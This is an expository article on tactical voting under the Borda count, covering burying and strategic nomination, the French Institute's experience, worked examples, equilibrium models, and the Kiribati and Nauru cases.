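In *The Borda count and agenda manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Dummett (1998) discusses introducing an option just below a favoured one on every voter's scale. He thinks strategic use of this device is "not greatly to be feared", although the device does point to a defect in how the count treats the distance between options. Feld and Grofman, however, consider the count so easy to manipulate through the list of alternatives that people should use it only where that list is "unambiguously defined".

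Green-Armytage's simulations give some support to both sides. He started with two candidates and measured how often a potential entrant could get a result it preferred by running and losing, if all voters were honest. Under the Borda count, this was possible in 1.5% of elections with one potential entrant and 13.9% with 35. Borda was the most vulnerable of the six rules he tested. With 35 potential entrants, the figure was 3.0% for plurality and 0.4% for instant-runoff voting. But a coalition of tactical voters could change the Borda winner more often, in 45% of three-candidate elections in the same model. The simulated entrants had random positions and entered one at a time, whereas a party can choose candidates for this purpose and nominate several at once.

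The danger therefore depends on who can nominate candidates and how easily. Elkind and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting a politician who closely resembles an existing candidate may be very difficult. It is easier for a party that can put up several of its own members, particularly if voters know little about them. It is easier still when the vote is between plans, since anyone can submit a slightly altered version of one. Hopeless candidates are easier to find than clones because they needn't resemble anyone.

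W's supporters can defend themselves against a clone by burying X beneath it, but only if they know which candidate to bury. Crooked Timber's *The Borda voting system is fatally defective* (2004) considers a contest between 60 Red and 40 Blue voters in which the Blues run two candidates. The Blues pick one at random and all rank it first, so the Reds can't tell which to put last. If places are worth 3, 2 and 1 points and half of the Reds guess wrongly, the Red candidate still wins by 220 points to 210. With a 54 to 46 split, the Blues win. The Reds break even with four-sevenths of the voters, or about 57%, the same share that Baharad and Nitzan found a coordinated majority needs with three candidates.

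The Reds can restore their advantage by running a second candidate, but the Blues can then add a third, and so on without limit. Crooked Timber concludes that the only remedy is to restrict who may stand, which in effect adds a first round of voting. Such a restriction would also limit the number of hopeless candidates.

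## When both camps bury: the French Academy's experience and a three-city vote

The counts so far have mostly assumed that X's supporters bury W while W's supporters vote honestly. If both camps bury, each ranks the other's candidate lower, and the points those candidates lose go to others and can elect someone hardly anybody wants. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace warned of something like this in 1795.

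### The debate in Paris

According to a well-known story, someone pointed out to Borda that voters could put their favourite's strongest competitor last, and he replied, "My scheme is intended only for honest men." Borda's memoir, in De Grazia's translation, does not discuss dishonest ranking. He may well have made the remark, but the evidence for it is late. Barnett cites Jean Mascart's biography of Borda, published in 1919, 120 years after Borda died.

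Even the memoir's date is uncertain. The year 1770 comes from a note in which Borda says he had presented the ideas fourteen years earlier. The firmly dated reading took place on 21 July 1784. Barnett suggests Borda wanted to establish priority over Condorcet, who was about to publish his own book on voting and arranged for Borda's paper to appear first.

Laplace's warning survives in his own words in *Leçons de mathématiques données à l'École Normale en 1795*, where he first gave a new justification for the Borda count. He supposed that each voter gives every candidate a number of balls in proportion to merit, but that the ballot shows only the order of these numbers. He averaged over all the numbers that fit a given order and found that the averages rise in equal steps from last place to first, as Borda's points do.

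Laplace concluded that the method would be the best if voters ranked candidates by merit, but that passions and private interests would lead them to put the rival they most feared in last place. This would give "a great advantage to the rivals of a mediocre merit" and make the method worse than those in common use. He gave no example or figures in the lecture. When he later expanded it, he added that the societies that had adopted the method had given it up after trying it.

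In 1795 the National Institute, which had replaced the royal academies, followed the recommendation of Pierre Daunou, a historian and statesman, and adopted the Borda count for electing members. Napoleon Bonaparte was elected to the Institute by this method, and in March 1800 he asked for a review of the voting system. Daunou carried out the review, presented his report in July 1801 and published it in 1803, by which time he had turned against the method.

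*La pensée politique francophone*, a set of university lecture slides, quotes Daunou's complaint about tactical voting in the Institute. He wrote that voters had helped their candidate by ranking him first, which Daunou considered fair, but also by deliberately putting the strongest competitors at the bottom of their lists. This is much better evidence than the story about Borda, because Daunou was describing an institution whose voting system he had helped to choose. However, the passage doesn't include the number of voters or identify an election that burying changed.

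The slides add an example with 21 voters, of whom 13 rank A, B, C and eight rank B, A, C. In ordinary Borda points, A leads B by 34 to 29. If all eight B supporters bury A, B wins by 29 to 26, although six would have been enough. Four of A's 13 supporters could then reverse the result by burying B.

Daunou also objected that which of two candidates finished ahead could depend on who else was on the list, and that a voter's ranking doesn't show how much more the voter esteems one candidate than another. Barnett thinks Daunou misread part of Borda's memoir but that his criticisms of the basic count were sound.

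Historians disagree about how long the Institute used the method. *Borda's method applied* (Stefansson, 1991) gives examples of the practice from the Academy's minutes, while the biographical page *Jean-Charles de Borda* reports Mascart's dates.

| Account | Adopted | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett | 1795 | After the review, the Institute kept the method for some kinds of election |
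| Stefansson | 1796 | Napoleon got it abolished in 1803 |
| Mascart | About year VI of the revolutionary calendar (1797–98) | The Academy had apparently abandoned it by year VIII (1799–1800), under Bonaparte's influence |

According to all three accounts, the method was in use in the late 1790s and Napoleon played some part in what followed. Burying was only one of Daunou's complaints, so manipulation by members does not fully explain why the Institute gave up the Borda count.

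### Orlando, New York and Iqaluit

A common example shows how Laplace's mediocre candidate might win. A hundred people on the east coast of North America are choosing a city to visit together. The options are Orlando, New York and Iqaluit, a small city in the Canadian Arctic.

| Voters | Honest ranking |
|---|---|
| 48 | Orlando, New York, Iqaluit |
| 44 | New York, Orlando, Iqaluit |
| 4 | Iqaluit, New York, Orlando |
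| 4 | Iqaluit, Orlando, New York |

Orlando wins with 144 points to New York's 140 and Iqaluit's 16. It is also the Condorcet winner, beating New York by 52 to 48 and Iqaluit by 92 to 8. Its margin over New York is four points, so five of New York's 44 supporters can elect New York by burying Orlando. Orlando's 48 supporters can respond by burying New York. Each burying ballot from either camp gives Iqaluit an extra point.

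| New York supporters who bury Orlando | Orlando supporters who bury New York | Orlando | New York | Iqaluit | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 144 | 140 | 16 | Orlando |
| 5 | 0 | 139 | 140 | 21 | New York |
| 5 | 2 | 139 | 138 | 23 | Orlando |
| 44 | 0 | 100 | 140 | 60 | New York |
| 44 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 | three-way tie |
| 44 | 48 | 100 | 92 | 108 | Iqaluit |

If five of New York's supporters bury Orlando, two of Orlando's supporters can restore its win by burying New York. But if all 44 of New York's supporters bury Orlando, it cannot win outright, however many of its supporters retaliate, because it has exactly 100 points, the average, and an outright winner needs more. If 40 of Orlando's supporters retaliate, all three cities tie, and a 41st elects Iqaluit.

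Iqaluit wins only if at least 85 of the 92 people who honestly rank it last bury by raising it to second place. If half of each camp does so, Orlando still wins, with 122 points to New York's 116 and Iqaluit's 62.

When all 92 bury, Iqaluit beats Orlando by 52 to 48 and New York by 56 to 44 on the ballots as cast. Any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner would therefore also choose Iqaluit. One such rule is Daunou's own proposal, which Barberà, Bossert and Suzumura (2021) analyse in *Daunou's Voting Rule and the Lexicographic Assignment of Priorities*. If there is no Condorcet winner, it removes any candidate who loses to all the others head to head, then elects the remaining candidate with the most first places.

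Daunou's rule protects Orlando if only New York's supporters bury. When all 44 do so, Iqaluit beats Orlando, Orlando beats New York and New York beats Iqaluit. No city loses to both of the others, so Orlando wins with 48 first places. Orlando's supporters do best to vote sincerely, because if they all bury New York in return, they elect Iqaluit.

Under the Borda count, the two camps face a similar dilemma. If each camp votes as a block, there are four possible results:

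| | New York's supporters vote honestly | New York's supporters bury Orlando |
|---|---|---|
| Orlando's supporters vote honestly | Orlando | New York |
| Orlando's supporters bury New York | Orlando | Iqaluit |

A camp that expects the other to bury does better by voting honestly, because it gets its second choice instead of its last. But each camp would rather bury while the other votes honestly, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Orlando's supporters might deter New York's by threatening to retaliate, but carrying out the threat would hurt them too.

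When everyone buries, a few voters can change the winner by returning to their honest ballots. If five of New York's supporters do so, Orlando wins with 105 points to Iqaluit's 103. If nine of Orlando's supporters do so instead, New York wins with 101 points to Orlando's 100 and Iqaluit's 99.

### When an unwanted candidate wins

With three candidates, mutual burying elects the least popular one if neither main camp contains half of the voters. Suppose that W's supporters all rank X last, X's supporters all rank W last, and c of the n voters rank C first. C gets two points from each of its c supporters and one from everybody else, for a total of n + c. W gets two points from each of its w supporters and at most one from each of C's, so its total is at most 2w + c. C therefore beats W if w is less than half of n, and the same reasoning applies to X. In the three-city vote, the main camps have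 48% and 44% of the voters.

W's majority prevents this in the original 60 to 40 election. If all 100 voters bury their rival, W wins with 120 points to C's 100 and X's 80. If all 40 of X's supporters bury W, only 21 of W's 60 supporters need to bury X to keep W ahead.

Adding one hopeless candidate, E, removes this protection. The 60 voters now honestly rank W, X, C, E, and the 40 rank X, W, C, E. If they all bury their rival and raise C to second place, the ballots are as follows:

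| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 60 | W, C, E, X |
| 40 | X, C, E, W |

C wins with 200 points to W's 180, X's 120 and E's 100, although every voter prefers both W and X to C. With m candidates, C gets m−2 points from every ballot, and W gets m−1 points from the share p of voters who support it. C beats W if

p < (m−2)/(m−1).

The limit is one half with three candidates, two-thirds with four and eight-ninths with ten. In a ten-candidate election, W could have the support of 88 of 100 voters and still lose to C by 800 points to 792.

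W's supporters can therefore overdo their retaliation. In the four-candidate election, suppose that all 40 of X's supporters have buried W and put C second. W has fallen from 260 points to 180, while X still has 240 and C has 140. Each of W's supporters who now votes W, C, E, X takes two points from X and gives one to C. W wins if between 31 and 39 of them do this. X wins if fewer than 30 do, and C wins if more than 40 do. W and X tie at exactly 30, and W and C tie at exactly 40.

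A safer reply is to put E in second place. If all 60 vote W, E, C, X, W wins with 180 points to E's 160, C's 140 and X's 120. The burying voters have raised two different candidates, neither of them enough to win. More generally, if the voters spread the middle places evenly among all the hopeless candidates, each of these gets the average score, and W, whom a majority ranks first, always gets more. In a ten-candidate election with a 60 to 40 split, W has 540 points, the eight hopeless candidates have 450 each and X has 360.

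The danger depends on how closely the voters agree about whom to raise. With four candidates, C needs second place on at least 81 of the 100 ballots to beat W. With ten candidates, 36 second places are enough if C averages four points on the other 64 ballots, as it would if those ballots spread it evenly over third to ninth place.

Voters might converge on the same candidate by accident, for instance if they all fill in the middle places in the order listed on the ballot. Sensible tactics might also lead them to the same candidate. If both camps ranked the middle candidates in reverse order of popularity, like the coalition in Durand's proof, they would put the same unpopular candidate second.

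### What voters would do if they expected burying

The voters in these examples bury a rival whether or not the result makes it sensible. In *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, Roger Myerson and Robert Weber (1993) instead look for behaviour that makes sense given the result it produces. Their voters share the same estimates of how likely each pair of candidates is to tie for first place, and each casts the ballot with the highest expected benefit. In equilibrium, these estimates must be consistent with the candidates' scores, so voters cannot treat a trailing candidate as a stronger contender than one who is ahead.

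Under plurality, a candidate can lose because supporters expect a loss and vote for someone else. Myatt (2007) describes equilibria of this kind, found by Myerson and Weber among others, in which the weaker of two challengers loses all its votes.

Under the Borda count with three candidates, the same belief undermines itself. If everyone thinks that only W and X can win, every voter ranks one of them first and the other last, including the voters who like C best. C comes second on all n ballots and gets n points, which is the average score. W and X share the remaining 2n points, so unless they tie, one of them finishes behind C. In the three-city vote, Orlando would have 104 points, Iqaluit 100 and New York 96. Iqaluit would win if its own eight supporters ranked it first, but they also think it can't win and rank it second.

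Voters with accurate expectations therefore can't ignore C, and this makes burying risky. Take a supporter of W who values electing W at 1, X at s and C at 0, where s is between 0 and 1. Changing the ballot from W, X, C to W, C, X moves one point from X to C. This helps W by one point against X, but it also helps C by one point against W and by two points against X. Write P(W, X) for the chance of a tie for first place between W and X, and likewise for the other pairs. In Myerson and Weber's model, burying pays if

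(1 − s) × P(W, X) > P(W, C) + 2s × P(X, C).

A voter who considers X exactly half as good as W has reason to bury X only if a tie between W and X is more than twice as likely as the two ties involving C combined. If it is exactly twice as likely, the voter has no reason to prefer either ballot, so some members of a camp can bury while others with the same preferences vote honestly. If every voter in the three-city election values the middle option at one half, the three-way tie at 100 points each can be an equilibrium. Iqaluit then has a real chance of winning, although 92 of the 100 voters like it least.

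Burt Monroe, a political scientist, extended Myerson and Weber's theory in *Raising Turkeys* (2001). A "turkey" is a candidate with little support who becomes a serious contender because voters use it to push rivals further down their ballots. Each voter in the theory acts alone, so this can happen without organised camps, but voters must know which candidates are close and by how much.

Dan Felsenthal's *Setting the Record Straight* (1996) discusses another theory, sophisticated voting, as applied to the Borda count. Sophisticated voters reject any ballot that never gives them a better result than some other ballot and sometimes gives them a worse one. They then assume everyone else has done the same and apply the same test to the ballots that remain.

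In the 60 to 40 election with three candidates, this reasoning leads both camps to bury. Voters first reject every ballot that puts their favourite last or their least-liked candidate first. C can then get at most one point per ballot, or 100 in all. C reaches 100 only if everyone puts C second, in which case W has 120. The voters can therefore see that C cannot win. The risk of electing C was their only reason not to bury, so all 100 bury and W wins.

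So if everyone is this sophisticated, universal burying elects the Condorcet winner. The argument fails in the three-city vote because Iqaluit's eight supporters could still give it a total of 108. It also fails in the four-candidate election, where C can get two points from a ballot without being anyone's first choice.

### Lehtinen's defence of dishonest voting

These models focus on who wins when voters behave strategically, and an unwanted winner is an obvious failure. *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men* (Lehtinen, 2007) instead measures utilitarian efficiency, which is how often a rule elects the candidate who gives the voters the greatest total utility. It simulates elections in which voters either rank the candidates honestly or cast the ballot with the highest expected utility. Under the Borda count, efficiency was higher with strategic voters than with honest ones,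 especially when some types of voter had stronger preferences than others.

The condition for when burying pays helps to explain how this can happen. Suppose that in the original 60 to 40 election, W's supporters like X nearly as much as W, while X's supporters think W is only slightly better than C:

| Voters | Value of W | Value of X | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 who prefer W | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
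| 40 who prefer X | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

Electing W gives a total of 64, and electing X gives 94. Honest ballots cannot show this difference, and W wins 160 points to 140.

Suppose the voters are unsure of the result and think a tie between C and either of the others is a tenth as likely as a tie between W and X. If we give a W–X tie a weight of 1, an X supporter gains 0.9 by burying W and risks 0.12, while a W supporter gains 0.1 by burying X and risks 0.28. So X's supporters bury W, and W's supporters vote honestly. X wins by 140 to 120, and total utility rises from 64 to 94.

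If the strengths of preference were reversed, W's supporters would bury X, and X's supporters would vote honestly. W would win, which would then give the higher total utility. In both cases, voters reveal something about the strength of their preferences by how much risk they will take.

This argument depends on voters being unsure whether C can win. If everybody knew that C could not win, burying would carry no risk, and even voters almost indifferent between W and X would do it. W would then win with 120 points to C's 100 and X's 80, and the ballots would again not show how strongly anyone felt. In Myatt's model, voters with private and imperfect information about the candidates' popularity vote strategically only to some extent. That model concerns plurality, but it gives some reason to doubt that real voters would all bury at once.

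Lehtinen's result also depends on judging outcomes by total utility, which means comparing one person's gain with another's loss. In the example, 40 voters who cared more overruled the 60 who preferred W. Someone who thinks the majority should decide would count this as a failure of the Borda count, however large the gain in utility.

Some simulated elections can also end very badly even when the overall rate of good results is higher. The voters in the example are better off because one camp decides that burying is too risky. If E joined the race and two organised camps ignored that risk, each burying its rival and putting C second, C would win and total utility would be zero.

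## The 1991 presidential nomination in Kiribati

In 1991, two factions in the parliament of Kiribati, a republic of 33 small islands in the central Pacific, used unwanted candidates in this way. They agreed to support each other's candidates for president. By also voting for two candidates whom few people took seriously, they kept the opposition leader off the national ballot. *Social Choice in the South Seas* (Reilly 2002) describes the episode and gives the full count, relying on a 1993 study by Howard Van Trease.

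### The nomination rule

The people of Kiribati elect their president, the Beretitenti, but parliament, the Maneaba ni Maungatabu, chooses the candidates from among its own members. The constitution requires three or four candidates. Under the *Election of Beretitenti Act* (1980), the Speaker called for names. If three or four members came forward, they all became candidates. If there were more than four (Reilly puts it at more than three), parliament held a secret ballot. Each member ranked four names, giving 4 points to the first, 3 to the second, 2 to the third and 1 to the fourth. The four members with the most points stood in a national election, in which each citizen had one vote and the candidate with the most votes won.

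The points first appeared in the *Election of Beretitenti Act 1979*, which parliament passed in the year of independence. According to the attorney general, the drafters used the 1978 regulations for electing the Chief Minister as a model. The *Election of Beretitenti (Amendment) Act 1980* transferred responsibility for the count from the Chief Justice to the Speaker but kept the same points.

Reilly calls this a classic Borda count, but it differed from the standard version in two ways. First, with eight candidates, a full Borda ballot would give 7 points to the first choice and 4 to the fourth. In Kiribati, the four candidates a member did not rank all got zero, so members could bury a rival by leaving him off the ballot. Second, there were four winners, so a rival's opponents had to get four other candidates ahead of him to keep him out.

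### Four factions and eight names

Ieremia Tabai, Kiribati's first president, had served the maximum of three terms and could not stand again in 1991. Four factions put forward two names each:

- The government nominated Teatao Teannaki, a former vice-president, and Boanareke Boanareke, a former minister.
- The opposition nominated its leader, Teburoro Tito, and Matakite Bamatang.
- The Waaki ae Boou, a group of independents, nominated Roniti Teiwaki and Beniamina Tinga.
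- The Reitan Kiribati, another independent group, nominated its leader, Tewareka Tentoa, and Tabwea Teitiniman.

Van Trease reported that as soon as counting began, it was obvious that the government and the Waaki ae Boou had agreed to exchange votes. They wanted Teannaki and Teiwaki on the national ballot, and Tito and Tentoa off it. Reilly gives the following count:

| Candidate | Faction | 1st places | 2nd places | 3rd places | 4th places | Points |
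|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teannaki | Government | 16 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 78 |
| Teiwaki | Waaki ae Boou | 12 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 69 |
| Boanareke | Government | 0 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 68 |
| Tinga | Waaki ae Boou | 0 | 11 | 13 | 4 | 63 |
| Tito | Opposition | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 53 |
| Bamatang | Opposition | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 32 |
| Teitiniman | Reitan Kiribati | 0 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 25 |
| Tentoa | Reitan Kiribati | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 22 |

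Each column adds up to 41, the number of members who voted. Teannaki and Teiwaki had 28 first places between them, so if every pact member ranked their own faction's leader first, the pact had 28 members and the other two factions had 13. All four of the pact's candidates won a place, and Tito came fifth.

### How the pact divided its points

Nobody published the individual ballots, but the totals suggest that on most of them, government members ranked Teannaki first and Teiwaki fourth, Waaki ae Boou members did the reverse, and both groups put the placeholders, Boanareke and Tinga, second and third in either order. This pattern accounts for nearly all of the placeholders' 25 second places and 26 third places, and for the 24 fourth places that went to the two leaders.

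Each faction ranked its ally's leader below two placeholders who were not serious contenders, but the ballots still put all four men well ahead of Tito. Each ballot of this kind gives five points to the two leaders together (4 + 1) and five to the two placeholders (3 + 2), so 28 such ballots give each pair 140 points.

If pact members had put the two leaders first and second, each ballot would have left only three points for the placeholders. The placeholders would have shared 84 points, so at least one would have finished with 42 or fewer. Tito, with 53, would have taken a place on the national ballot.

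The placeholders in Kiribati had to win places, unlike the hopeless candidates in the earlier sections' single-winner elections, who are useful because they can absorb points without winning. Without the placeholders, the pact would have had only two candidates for at least three places, and its members would have had to give their other two votes to candidates from rival factions. The members could still have kept Tito out by raising Bamatang and Teitiniman above him, but those two might have campaigned seriously.

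The pact made less difference to Tentoa. Reilly writes that Tentoa and Tito both received strong first-place support, but Tentoa had only three first-place votes and finished last, 41 points behind Tinga. Even if the pact had let Tito be nominated, Tentoa would have needed many more votes from other factions.

### How close Tito came

Tito finished ten points behind Tinga, who took the last nomination. If three members of the pact had given their third-place votes, worth two points each, to Tito instead of Tinga, Tito would have finished ahead by 59 to 57. Two members would have been enough if they had switched their second-place votes, which were worth three points each.

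Some members apparently broke the pact, but because the ballot was secret, its leaders could not have known who. Tito appeared on 15 ballots, but only 13 ballots had Tito or Tentoa in first place, so at least two members who put Teannaki or Teiwaki first must also have given Tito points.

Tito's own side could not have prevented his defeat. If Tentoa's three supporters had all ranked Tito second, ranking him first instead would have raised his total by three points to 56, still seven short of Tinga's.

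The pact could also have managed with slightly fewer members. Suppose that k of the 41 members divide their points equally among four candidates. Each candidate gets 10k/4 points. The other 41 − k members can give a single rival at most four points each. The group fills all four places, whatever the others do, if

2.5k > 4(41 − k), which simplifies to k > 25.2.

With perfect coordination, 26 members could have kept Tito out. Each of their four candidates would have received 65 points, and the other 15 members could have given Tito at most 60. With 25 members, the weakest of the four could have received at most 62 points, and Tito could have received 64. The pact therefore had two more members than it needed, but it didn't divide its points equally. Teannaki received 15 more points than Tinga, so a few defectors could have let Tito in.

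### The national election

Boanareke and Tinga returned to their home islands after the nomination and did not campaign. Teannaki won the national election with 46% of the vote to Teiwaki's 42%. Tinga received about 7% and Boanareke between 4% and 5%, so the placeholders together took about 12%. Reilly's article gives their combined share as less than 10%, which is slightly too low.

The placeholders may still have changed the outcome. Teannaki beat Teiwaki by 961 votes, while the placeholders received more than 2,500. Teiwaki would have become president if they had not been on the ballot and enough of their voters had preferred him to Teannaki.

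Many voters were surprised that Tito and Tentoa, two of the country's more popular politicians, were missing from the ballot. Van Trease wondered how long people would tolerate a system that had the effect of "eliminating popular candidates through backroom political manoeuvering".

### A majority that took every place

Reilly treats the nomination as a clear case of strategic manipulation, and the pattern of votes supports this. It is hard to believe that nearly all members of two separate factions honestly preferred both placeholders to their ally's leader. The case is good evidence that politicians in a small assembly can coordinate this kind of voting with few defections.

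The Kiribati nomination is much weaker evidence that a small group can defeat a Condorcet winner, because the pact had 28 of the 41 members, or 68%. This majority used the Borda count to deny a minority any of the four places, whereas in the worked elections a minority used it to overrule a majority. If parliament had been choosing one person and the same 28 members had agreed on a candidate, they could have won under any ordinary majority rule without burying anybody.

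The more natural complaint is that 13 members, almost a third of those voting, got none of the candidates they wanted. Giving each member a single vote and choosing the four candidates with the most votes could have prevented this. Tito's ten supporters could then have guaranteed him a place, because the other 31 members could not have given four rivals ten votes each.

The ballots also cannot show whether Tito was a Condorcet winner, because members may not have voted according to their true preferences. He could have been one among members of parliament. Suppose Tentoa's three supporters preferred Tito to both of the pact's leaders. Tito would then have beaten Teannaki if eight of Teiwaki's 12 supporters also preferred him, and Teiwaki if eight of Teannaki's 16 supporters did. Members of both factions might have considered Tito the best alternative to their own leader and left him off their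 ballots for that reason.

But they might equally have thought he would make a bad president. In that case, leaving him off was honest, and only their high ranking of the placeholders was tactical. The national election could not show Tito's standing with the public because he was not a candidate.

The conditions were unusually favourable to tactical voting. There were only 41 voters, they belonged to known factions, and two leaders could agree on instructions for 28 of them. Reilly thinks similar manipulation is possible in a mass election but unlikely, because voters would need a great deal of information and have to act together.

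### The 1994 nomination and the end of the points system

Three years later, Teannaki himself "failed to gain nomination", as the High Court of Kiribati recorded in *Teannaki v Tito* (1996). His term had ended in May 1994, when parliament was dissolved, and the four candidates in that September's election were Tito, Tentoa, Teiwaki and Taberannang Timeon. The two men whom the pact had excluded in 1991 finished first and second, with Tito winning 51% of the vote.

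There is little evidence that this was revenge, although it looks like it. Teannaki's failure implies that there were more than four names, so members must have used the points system, but the court's judgment does not include the count. Tito had helped bring down Teannaki's government, and Teannaki may simply have had too few supporters left in parliament. Tito's victory suggests that he had wide popular support by 1994, but it is weaker evidence of his support in 1991, before the government fell.

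Parliament abolished the points in 2002. Tito, still president, signed the *Election of the Beretitenti (Amendment) Act 2002* on 16 October. Since then, members have voted in two rounds whenever there are more than four candidates. Each member has one vote per round. The top two candidates in the first round win places, and the second round fills the remaining places with the top two from the rest.

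The attorney general said the purpose was to make the selection "more straightforward" by replacing preferential voting with a simple system. He did not mention tactical voting or the events of 1991 in his memorandum. Tito had obvious reasons to dislike the old method, but he had been president for eight years before it was repealed, so the repeal is poor evidence that Kiribati abandoned the Borda count because of burying.

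The new rule would not necessarily have saved Tito in 1991 either. A pact of 28 members could have divided its votes equally between two candidates in the first round, giving them 14 each. The other 13 members could not have put Tito ahead of either candidate. The pact could then have done the same for its other two candidates in the second round. Every member of the pact would have had to comply, since a single switch to Tito would have given him 14 votes and left one of the pact's candidates with 13. The new rule therefore raises the number of members needed to control all four places from 26 to 28, in a parliament of 41.

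In 2007 the main opposition party again failed to get a candidate onto the national ballot. RNZ's *Kiribati presidential election without top opposition candidates* (2007) reported that three of the four candidates came from the majority party of the previous parliament, and the fourth was the finance minister. The unsuccessful nominees called for a boycott. One of them, Harry Tong, asked the High Court to annul the selection, arguing that the ballot had not been secret and that the Speaker had wrongly excluded him and another nominee from a third round of voting. In *Tong v Chief Justice* (2007), the court dismissed this part of the case because the constitution leaves such questions to the Chief Justice personally.

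The two-round rule was still in force in November 2024, according to the ACE Project's *Comparative Data*, a reference source on electoral systems. Before that year's presidential election, the regional news service PINA reported that parliament had blocked another nominee, Lambourne, whom many saw as the only credible alternative to the president, Taneti Maamau. Opposition politicians again backed a boycott. Maamau won with 55% of the vote.

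## Nauru and Slovenia: how other points scales and short ballots change the effect

Kiribati's members of parliament used points only in votes among themselves. Neighbouring Nauru uses them in general elections, but on a different scale. A first place is worth 1 point, a second place ½, a third place ⅓, and so on down to 1/m for last place among m candidates.

Reilly traces this scale to 1971. Nauru had inherited instant-runoff voting from Australia, which administered the island until independence in 1968. Desmond Dowdall, the secretary for justice, persuaded the cabinet to keep the ballot paper but add up points instead of transferring votes. It is unclear whether Dowdall knew of Borda's work or came up with the idea independently. The method became known as the Dowdall system, and Nauru's Supreme Court upheld it in 1977.

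Voting is compulsory in Nauru, and a ballot is valid only if the voter numbers every candidate. When Reilly wrote, seven districts elected two members each and one elected four, and the candidates with the most points won the seats. By-elections for a single seat still used instant-runoff voting. Nauru would therefore not use the Dowdall scale for a single-seat contest like the 60 to 40 election, but applying the scale to that election shows how it affects burying.

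### The 60 to 40 election on the Dowdall scale

W gets 1 point from each of 60 voters and ½ from each of the other 40, for a total of 80. X gets 1 point from each of those 40 and ½ from each of the 60, for a total of 70. Adding candidates at the bottom of every ballot changes neither total, so W's lead stays at 10 points.

A voter who drops W from second place to last takes ½ − 1/m points from W. X therefore wins only if more than 10/(½ − 1/m) = 20 + 40/(m−2) voters bury W.

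| Candidates | Points W loses per burying ballot | Burying voters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/6 | 61, but only 40 are available |
| 4 | 1/4 | 41, but only 40 are available |
| 5 | 3/10 | 34 |
| 7 | 5/14 | 29 |
| 12 | 5/12 | 25 |
| 23 | 21/46 | 22 |
| 43 | 41/86 | 21 |

On the Dowdall scale, burying fails with three candidates even if all 40 of X's supporters take part, and with four it can only force a tie at 70 points. Adding more hopeless candidates still helps X, but at least 21 voters must bury W however many candidates stand, because each ballot takes less than half a point from W. Under the Borda count, one voter was enough with 23 candidates. With 23 candidates and an electorate of 100,000 divided in the same proportions, X would need 21,905 burying voters on the Dowdall scale and 953 under Borda.

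The scale also protects a majority favourite more than Borda does. Under Kondratev and Nesterov's formula for points scales, the share of first choices that guarantees a win is (2m−2)/(3m−2), where m is the number of candidates. This share is four-sevenths with three candidates and never reaches two-thirds. With ten candidates, X needs at least 36 supporters out of 100 voters to defeat a candidate whom all the other voters rank first, compared with 11 under Borda.

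Compromising, however, becomes more powerful. The earlier voter honestly ranks five candidates C, X, W, E, F. Under Borda, this voter can shift the margin between X and W by three points, two of which come from burying W. On the Dowdall scale, raising X to first place gives X another half point, while burying W takes away only 2/15 of a point. A voter whose favourite cannot win therefore has much the same reason to abandon that candidate as under plurality.

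Burying can still succeed in a close election. In the three-city vote, Orlando leads New York by 73⅓ points to 71⅓ on the Dowdall scale. Thirteen of New York's supporters can put New York ahead by burying Orlando, compared with five under Borda. But if all 92 supporters of the two main cities bury their rival, Orlando wins with 66 points to New York's 63⅓ and Iqaluit's 54, whereas the same ballots elected Iqaluit under Borda. Second place on the Dowdall scale is worth only half as much as first, so it is harder to elect an unwanted candidate by accident.

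### What is known about voting in Nauru

Filling several seats changes which rival is worth burying. If the 60 to 40 election filled two seats, W and X would both win, and X's supporters would gain nothing by burying W. Burying a candidate makes sense only if that candidate might take the last seat from someone the voter prefers.

Reilly found no evidence of damaging tactical voting in Nauru's general elections, but added that there was "precious little evidence for its absence, either". Nobody had studied the country's elections systematically. Reilly's doubts about coordination in mass elections apply less to Nauru, where most districts had only a few hundred voters and family ties strongly influenced how people voted. A large family might be able to agree on a ranking without a party to organise it.

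Later evidence points towards some manipulation. Jon Fraenkel and Bernard Grofman (2014), in *The Borda Count and its Real-World Alternatives*, reported a Nauruan MP's account of "buffer candidates". The name suggests candidates meant to fill the places between a favourite and a serious rival. If a voter ranks one buffer second, a rival who would have been second drops to third and loses 1/6 of a point. Two buffers cost the rival 1/4 of a point and three cost 3/10, so the first lowers the rival's score by more than the next two combined. One politician's account is evidence that people in Nauru know the tactic, but it doesn't establish how many voters use it or whether it has ever changed a result.

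*Választás Nauruban* ("Election in Nauru"), a more recent but undated post on a Hungarian blog, was written a week after a general election. According to the post, both tactical voting and strategic nomination are visible in Nauru, and candidates give voters guides to ranking their rivals in the way that most helps the candidate who issued the guide. Such guides would solve much of the coordination problem that Reilly had in mind.

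The post also describes the count in a four-seat district with 12 candidates. The winner of the fourth seat was only sixth on first places. The candidate who lost the seat as a result finished sixth, with a strikingly large number of last places. Successful burying would produce this pattern, but so would many voters honestly disliking that candidate, and we can't tell which happened from the totals alone. Last places matter most when they come from voters who would otherwise have ranked the candidate near the top. With 12 candidates, dropping someone from second place to last takes away 5/12 of a point, while dropping them from sixth takes away only 1/12.

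### Ballots that may be left incomplete

Nauru's voters must rank every candidate, so they cannot take points from a rival without moving other candidates up. If voters may leave names off, the effect of burying depends on how short ballots are scored.

One possibility is to keep the first choice at m−1 points and give unranked candidates nothing. Call this the full-points rule. Another is to lower all the points on a short ballot, so that a voter who ranks r candidates gives r points to the first, r−1 to the second and 1 to the last. Call this the reduced-points rule. With three candidates, a supporter of X can cast these ballots:

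| Ballot | Full-points rule: X, W, C | Reduced-points rule: X, W, C |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: X, W, C | 2, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 1 |
| X only | 2, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| X, C | 2, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 1 |

Under the full-points rule, naming only X takes a point from W without giving it to anyone else. In the 60 to 40 election, X still needs 21 such voters, but C's total stays at zero. With 23 candidates, one voter who names only X can still defeat W, now without having to rank the 21 hopeless candidates. Kiribati's four-name ballot had a similar weakness, although members there had to use all four votes.

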